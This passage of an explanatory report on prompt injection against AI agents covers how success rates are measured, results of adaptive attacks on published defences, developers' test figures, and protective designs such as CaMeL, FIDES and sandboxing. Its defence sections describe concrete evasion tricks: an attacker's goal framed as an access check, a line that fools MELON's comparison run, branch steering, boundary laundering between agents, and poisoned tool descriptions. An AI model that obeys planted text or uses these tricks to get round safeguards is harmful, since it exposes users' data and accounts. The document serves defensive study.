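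An injection in a private mailbox or company repository leaves no such public trace. The evidence may exist only in the logs of the victim and the vendor, who may not recognise the attack or decide not to disclose it. The agent's actions can also look like ordinary use of the victim's account. The known incidents are therefore a minimum count, and the large share involving developer tools may partly reflect where researchers can look.

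## How often do injections succeed against current models?

Public incidents cannot show how often injections succeed, because failed attempts usually go unnoticed. Researchers and developers estimate the rate by attacking agents in tests, but the results depend heavily on the conditions. According to the news site VentureBeat, in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

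### What a success rate measures

Testers usually make many attempts in each of several scenarios, and they can report success per attempt or per scenario. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, with 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario could be anywhere from 10%, if all the successes came in one scenario, to 100%, if they were spread across all ten. The rate per attempt is more relevant to an attacker who plants one text and can't retry, while the rate per scenario is more relevant to one who can keep rewriting a bug report until a version works.

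The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, by giving an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and calculated the rate as a percentage of the attacks the model encountered. Text on a page that Claude never opened presumably did not count. This method isolates the model's resistance, but a real attacker also has to get the text in front of the agent.

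A fixed test uses a stored list of attacks, often ones that fooled earlier models, while an adaptive attacker revises the attack to suit the target. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that "adaptive" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers use it to describe an attacker who knows which defence is in place, while security researchers use it to describe one who watches how the target responds and tries again. A test can include either kind of adaptation without the other.

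Products often have safeguards around the model, so the attack success rate for the model alone can differ greatly from the rate for the product. In Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A company that runs the same model in its own client does not get those safeguards, so the 8.0% rate is more relevant to it.

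An agent that refuses every task would have an attack success rate of 0%, so careful testers also measure how well it does its job. Benign utility is the share of tasks it completes without an attack, and utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks it completes during one. He, Wang and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a filter that looks for injections, on the small open model Qwen3-4B. With the filter, one kind of attack succeeded in 0.24% of cases, but the agent completed 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.90% without the filter. This was probably because the filter discarded the useful part of a document along with the injection. High utility under attack does not mean the attack failed, because an agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's.

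### Repeated attempts

If each injection attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%. A system with a low success rate per attempt can therefore still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

Developers' own results show that real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems, attacked Opus 4.5 up to 100 times, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan's newer benchmark allows up to 15 attempts, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results for later models. The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

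| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

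The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest after many attempts. On Opus 4.6, the measured rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level after about eight.

The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding in every scenario, in which case attacks would succeed in 63% of scenarios within 100 attempts. It could also mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, in which case the total stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Most tests fall between these extremes. Attempts also resemble each other, so a model that has resisted one wording will probably resist a close variant.

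The formula tends to overstate the danger from someone who repeats similar attacks. But an attacker who learns from failed attempts may succeed more often than it predicts, because the later attempts are better than the first.

A low success rate is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who can reach many agents. If the same text reaches 10,000 agents and works 0.2% of the time, it succeeds 20 times on average, even if the attempts are not independent. If the agents all run the same model, though, most texts will probably work on almost none of them and an occasional one will work on many.

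### AgentDojo

Much academic research on injection uses AgentDojo, a test environment that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel service and a bank. According to Maloyan and Namiot, it contains 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases.

In a security test, the agent works on an ordinary request with simulated tools. The tester plants an injection, such as an instruction to send money to the attacker's account, in the data that one of these tools returns. When the agent stops, one check determines whether it completed the user's task and another whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The same runs yield both the utility under attack and the attack success rate. Benign utility comes from running the 97 tasks without injections.

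AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and stored attacks have largely become too easy for current models. In He, Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, completed 93.81% of the ordinary tasks without any added defence, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. Several defences reduce the stored attacks' success rate to 1% or 2%, but these low rates are a poor guide to how new attacks will perform. When an automated attacker could rewrite its text up to 248 times, it succeeded on 28 of 40 task pairs against the same undefended Qwen model and on 37 of 40 against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had trained to rank its sources. The simulated tasks are therefore still useful when tested with stronger attacks.

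Other fixed tests have also become less useful as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, meaning that nearly all scored close to the maximum. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Gray Swan's newer benchmark replaced an older one because Claude models had nearly saturated it.

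### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to the defence they face. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The automated attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores how the target responds, and uses the most promising texts to produce the next set. Nasr and colleagues used four methods and chose whichever seemed most likely to work on each defence.

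- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. The researchers found these unreliable for language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains another language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
- Search methods keep the best texts and have a language model rewrite them, much as a breeder selects from each generation.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

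The table shows the success of the automated attacks. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten against injection.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Changing the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Changing the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
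| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

On AgentDojo's stored attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign, a successor to the SecAlign method described earlier, had 2%. The search method's successful attacks show why it succeeded more often than the stored ones. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. The search method found a text that presented the attacker's goal as an access check the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request does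 not help here, because the model treats the attacker's goal as a step in carrying out that request.

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the outside text. An attacker who knew this added a line to the injected text telling any system that was only summarising it to ignore its instructions. The harmful call then appeared only in the real run, so the comparison did not catch it.

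The human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the search method succeeded in 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much effort that would take. They assumed ample computing power and, for the filters, gave the search method the filter's own confidence score, which an attacker filing a bug report would not normally see. They also warn that the success rates are not comparable across defences, because each test followed the original paper's set-up, so PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of the 12. The results do show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security.

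A weaker attacker can have a much lower success rate against the same defence. He, Wang and colleagues' search attack succeeded on 12.5% of tasks against Meta SecAlign, and on only 17.5% without the defence. Their attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model, and their target, Llama-8B, completed only about 40% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before any defensive training. A model that often fails at its user's task may also fail at the attacker's, which makes it look safer than it is.

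### The survey of 78 studies

Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 survey of 78 studies, cited in the first section for its ranking of attackers, reports a success rate above 85% for adaptive attacks against leading defences. The survey's general warning is sound, but it is not a good source for rates.

Maloyan and Namiot say when describing their method that they ran no experiments, but elsewhere they refer to "tested platforms" and "our evaluations". The abstract mentions 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while the introduction lists 31 and 12. Their ratings of coding agents, from "low" risk for Claude Code to "critical" for Cursor, are based mainly on the products' features.

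Some of the survey's figures also differ from their sources. The survey lists Nasr and colleagues' success rates as 89% against PIGuard and 78% against Model Armor, but they reported 71% and more than 90%, respectively. It also includes TaskTracker and Instruction Detection in that evaluation, although neither was among the 12 defences tested. For AIShellJack, it lists data theft as the most successful type of attack, at 84%, but the original study found that data theft succeeded much less often than attacks that only gathered information.

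The survey also mixes different kinds of success rate. Its figure of over 85% for MCPSecBench is the share of attack types that worked on at least one platform. An attack type could count by working once on one product, so the figure cannot be the chance that a given attack succeeds. The survey is more useful as a guide to the literature and a classification of attacks.

### What developers report

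The most recent figures for leading commercial models come mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, covers injection alongside deliberate misuse. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra that September.

| Model | Test and who ran it | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection, by OpenAI | Automated attacker, rate per query | 0.21% |
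| Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and screen control, on Gray Swan's benchmark | One attempt; within 15 attempts | 0.2%; 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, by Anthropic | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, by Anthropic | Per attempt, without and with safeguards | 31.5%; 0.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, by Anthropic | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control, by Anthropic | Within 200 attempts, without and with safeguards | 78.6%; 57.1% |

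Astra and Opus 5 have almost the same rate per attempt, but the rates come from different tests, so the match is a coincidence. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which is presumably the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor that the card generally uses for comparison. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so Astra should do well against this kind of attacker. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker kept out of training, but OpenAI describes no such separation for its internal injection tests. The card also describes an evaluation with Gray Swan.

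Gray Swan's benchmark allows a fairer comparison between companies because every model faces the same test. The most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic was Muse Spark, for which 16.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, ten times that for Opus 5. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Anthropic helped Gray Swan develop the test on which its own model did best, but the British and American government institutes that test AI were also involved, which makes the result more credible than a company's own claim. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure how well Opus 5 would resist attacks designed specifically for it.

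The browser results improved sharply within two months. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes the tests of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Safeguards cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, and to zero when the model also answered without its extended reasoning. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's July report of no successes against Opus 5. The 129 scenarios were not a random sample of what browser agents encounter, and even if they had been, no successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. "Solved" is also too strong a word for a result from the company's own attacker.

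Differences between figures from separate system cards do not reliably show a trend, because the scenarios or the attacker may have changed. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 8.0% without safeguards in the earlier Chrome tests, and the newer Opus 4.8 had 31.5% in its browser tests, but this does not mean that the model got worse. Comparisons within one test are safer, such as the fall from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Some companies also disclose much less than others. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI reported a single test of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, according to VentureBeat.

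Independent tests partly support the developers' findings. Claude Code and Codex resisted all the published injections that He, Chen and colleagues hid in a README file. But Opus 4.5 did worse in Khan's tests of Cline's set-up, in Skill-Inject and in MCPSecBench. In those tests, the hostile text was part of the task, a skill or a tool description, so the model had some reason to follow it. A low success rate for injections hidden in web pages or documents may not apply to these cases.

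These independent results also mostly concern older models. Anthropic has released more models since Opus 5, including Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Outside researchers usually publish months after a release, so the public has to rely mainly on developers' own claims about the newest models.

### Does training on more attacks help?

Developers increasingly train models on attacks found by automated attackers. He, Wang and colleagues tested the intuitive assumption that an attacker that succeeds more often produces better training material. They used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B.

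Each tool attacked each model on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every attack that worked. They then trained the models on these collections in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. In reinforcement learning, the model acts on its own and is rewarded only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. With two models and two training methods, the researchers could compare the tools in four set-ups.

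PISmith was more successful than RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo task pairs, using three attacks that were not in the training. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the best of the three attacks succeeded on. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own attack tool.

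| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collections gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only one of these differences is large. Even that difference, 19 tasks against 11, is only suggestive with 40 tasks. In the other three set-ups, the two tools were one or two tasks apart, which could easily be chance. On Llama-8B, the collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 attacks against 1,671). Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected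 Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore describe known weak spots in small models and do not estimate how often a commercial agent would fail.

The researchers suspect that the attack tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by reusing it on other tasks than by looking for a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy such features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) similarly criticizes most tools for finding injections because they aim for a high success rate and do nothing to ensure a variety of techniques.

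He, Wang and colleagues measured variety by having a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reducing these descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. Another model scored how well those strategies explained a new attack, from 0 to 1. For attacks from outside the collections, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE-Red uses the same score to guide its search. Each successful attack receives an extra reward of 1 minus the score, so the reward is larger for attacks that existing strategies explain less well. PIPETTE-Red's score on the outside attacks reached about 0.60.

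PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and its collections gave the strongest defence in all four set-ups. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. The better results are consistent with variety helping, but they do not show that variety caused the improvement, because the collections also differed in size and sampling method.

Some of this training made the models much less useful. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed 15.46% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 40.21%. The complete PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It rewards individual words in the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the final outcome, so the agent learns where it went wrong. With this method, Llama-8B completed 41.24% of the ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B 64.95%, slightly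 more than before training.

The complete PIPETTE method reduced the highest attack success rate from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. The attackers could rewrite their text about 250 times and learn from the agent's responses, but they were not told how PIPETTE worked. MELON also looked stronger before the attacker knew its design, so attacks on PIPETTE may succeed more often when the attacker knows its design and uses a more capable model.

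## How can damage be limited when the model has been misled?

Even the most resistant models follow some injections, so designers also limit what a model can do if it obeys an attacker. Agents often have more access than a task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Software around the model can restrict those actions, and some restrictions hold however persuasive the planted text is.

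### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An agent is at risk of data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant has all three almost by definition. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's email that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them.

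Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, but cutting off external communication is difficult because displaying an image can be enough to send data out, as in EchoLeak. Willison writes that vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking the specific route the data took, and that they cannot do this for users who combine tools from several sources.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

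- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta suggests three ways to bring an email assistant within the rule. It could read only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could run in a test environment with no real data. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

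The two rules miss different harms. An assistant that can sort and delete mail but cannot send anything out does not complete the trifecta, yet a hostile email could still get it to delete a fraud warning from the user's bank. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists hiding information from the user among an attacker's possible goals. The Rule of Two covers the deletion because deleting an email changes state.

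An assistant that only reads mail and answers questions satisfies the Rule of Two, but it can still mislead its user. A hostile email might lead it to report that a supplier has new bank details, and the user might then pay the attacker. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome. That seems too mild, since the user can lose money this way.

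Meta's trusted-recipients option also leaves a gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating mail within an organisation as safe, because an assistant misled by injected instructions could use the user's own account to ask a coworker to ignore an alert or approve a sensitive action.

The coding agent in the cloned repository has all three of Meta's properties, since it reads strangers' text, can access the developer's credentials and runs commands. Meta's coding example removes the first property by filtering out data from untrusted authors. That would not work for the login bug, because the task comes from a stranger's report. The developer would have to keep her credentials out of the agent's reach or supervise what it does.

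### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six design patterns that restrict an agent to narrower work.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
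|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
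| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and a second model without tools reads the untrusted text | Alter the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Alter the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, before the removal |

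Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. A fixed plan gives less protection when the tools are more flexible. If the plan allows the agent to search for files and move them, an injection could still make it copy private documents to a public drive.

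### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds labels that record where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a three-line program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message. In the slightly longer version here, the user wants to send Bob a private draft budget.

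1. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It has not seen any chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, has a second model extract Bob's address, opens the budget and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them in a variable, with a label that records their source and who may read them. The planner never sees the contents.
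3. The second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the chat.
4. The interpreter opens the budget. Its label lists the user, Bob and a colleague, Carol, as permitted readers.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

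Suppose an attacker posts in the channel, instructing the assistant to forward the user's mailbox. The instruction has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model that reads the message cannot call tools. Researchers call this control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan.

The attacker might instead claim that Bob has a new address. The second model may then return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the program will try to send the budget there. The policy blocks this because the attacker is not among the budget's permitted readers. Separating the two models would not be enough, since the plan is unchanged and only a value in it is wrong.

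The choice of policy also affects honest requests. A stricter policy might require every recipient's address to come from a trusted source. That would stop the attacker, but it would also keep the user from reaching Bob, whose real address comes from the same untrusted channel. The policy based on readers allows the honest request, but it would also let the budget go to Carol if the attacker supplied her address as Bob's, because she has permission to read it.

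CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches each tool call. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, and a model checker then examines every possible path through them for violations. This lets a company require that its security agent close or escalate every incident ticket it opens, or never disconnect a computer without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. The method assumes a loop can repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

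The labels can be wrong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses a flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted message mentions a merger. If no message does, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the messages' contents.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

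According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminates nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests support the claim about attacks better than the claim about performance.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, adapted the released CaMeL code and ran it on AgentDojo. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, with no successful attacks, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which keeps the usual loop of one tool call after another, completed 59. During attacks, CaMeL completed the user's task in 195 of the 629 cases and SecureClaw in 356.

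Results depend on the set-up, and a rival's test may not show CaMeL at its best. The planner writes its program before any tool returns output, so it needs information about the output's format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description to get reasonable results. CaMeL's developers had done the same in their own tests.

With those descriptions in place, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. The tasks involve several agents, each of which ran CaMeL. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that CaMeL reduces task completion less for models that plan better.

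Most of the failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add the step then, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner choose one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Data derived from several sources takes the stricter label in each case. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

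{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

A summary of two files is trusted only if both files are. The client applies two main policies before a tool call. It allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and it sends information only to people who are allowed to read it.

These rules would block much of an ordinary agent's useful work, because once the model reads one untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them.

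Suppose a user asks the assistant to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner needs a yes-or-no answer about whether there is a request, but not the text of the emails.

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the three emails in a variable.
2. An isolated model reads them and answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
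3. The planner looks at the answer. The policy can permit this because a single yes or no is very unlikely to carry an instruction.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

A hostile email could still create a fake meeting with misleading details, but it could not make the planner send mail or delete anything.

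Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with an ordinary planner, with and without the policy checks. The last four columns of the table give the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
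| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks but reduced the number of tasks completed, and FIDES recovered some of that loss. Averaged over the four settings, it completed 50.0% of tasks, compared with 41.9% for the ordinary planner with checks and 84.3% without them. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are old, and newer ones may lose less of their task completion to the checks.

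The zeros in the table need qualification. Costa and colleagues removed cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks but they considered permitted or harmless, such as Slack messages that the policy allowed and injections that changed only the wording of a text. They also marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company deploying FIDES would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing which ones attackers will use.

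### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Some of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked many of these, as its designers intended, because the file was untrusted. The build guide in the cloned repository poses the same problem, since the developer wants the agent to follow instructions a stranger wrote. The login bug is not much easier, because the agent has to read the report and the code before deciding what to change.

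Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this a basic limit of both CaMeL and FIDES. They adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In their version of CaMeL, the planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write a program that covers whatever might appear. The program may, for instance, check for a cookie notice and dismiss it if there is one. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

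On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That is better than one might expect with a blind planner, but a user would still notice the loss.

Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack called branch steering, which adds no actions to the program. The attacker puts a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The program already includes steps to check for a cookie notice and click on it, so when the model that looks at the screen finds the fake one, the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site.

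Label-based policies can cover an action such as emailing a budget to a stranger, but they are hard to apply to a click at a certain point on the screen, which could have many different effects. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model confirm the first model's reading of the screen. They also designed attacks to exploit each check's weaknesses.

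### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address, then asked the system to send Julie a summary on Slack.

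The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as data, and their programs did not change. The coordinator then put the summary in its written request to the messaging agent. An agent's planner treats the request it receives as trusted, so the messaging agent's planner took the attacker's instruction as part of its task. The planner wrote a program that sent the Slack message and emailed the details to the attacker.

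Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a written instruction and a separate set of variables. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output. Everything that came from a tool goes into the variables, which the receiving planner cannot read. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents.

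| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers traced every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents to boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against it. Multi-CaMeL's protection against new actions does not depend on how an attack is worded, as long as the interpreter tracks the labels correctly.

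### When the configuration is hostile

These designs all rely on trusting whoever configures the agent. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the system messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a similar assumption in CaMeL, which treats the user prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. This is reasonable for a company that writes its own email assistant, but less so for the cloned repository, where a stranger wrote the instruction file and may have supplied tools as well.

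In the shadowing attack from Invariant Labs, the attacker claims in a hostile tool's description that all email must go to a particular address. CaMeL's planner reads the tool descriptions before it writes its program, so it could write the attacker's address into the code. CaMeLoT treats any value that the planner writes into the program itself as trusted. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would therefore allow email to the attacker's address.

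A policy that restricts who may read the budget might still protect it, because the attacker is not on the list of permitted readers. But the attacker may be able to corrupt that check too. FIDES gets its labels from the tools that fetch the data, so if the client accepted a hostile server's labels, the server could mark its own text as trusted. Anyone who can edit the policy can also change it to allow the transfer.

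Hooks bypass CaMeL and FIDES because they run without a step in the planner's program and without a policy check. Both defenses are therefore useful only if something else controls who can write the configuration.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox that encloses the client and everything the client starts can also confine a hostile hook or tool server, whether or not the model was misled. Anthropic's cloud sessions limit damage in this way, and so does Meta's example of a web research assistant, which uses a restricted browser that is not logged in to any of the user's accounts. The assistant can read hostile pages and send requests anywhere, but it has access to little that an attacker could steal.

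The main weakness of sandboxing is that useful work has to leave the sandbox, as the harmful pull request did in NVIDIA's test of Codex. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that answers questions about a company's databases and writes code to analyse the results. Running that code in a sandbox with only the necessary connections stops many attacks without making the agent less useful. But the sandbox has to contain the data, and an injection can still leak it through the analysis or chart that the agent returns.

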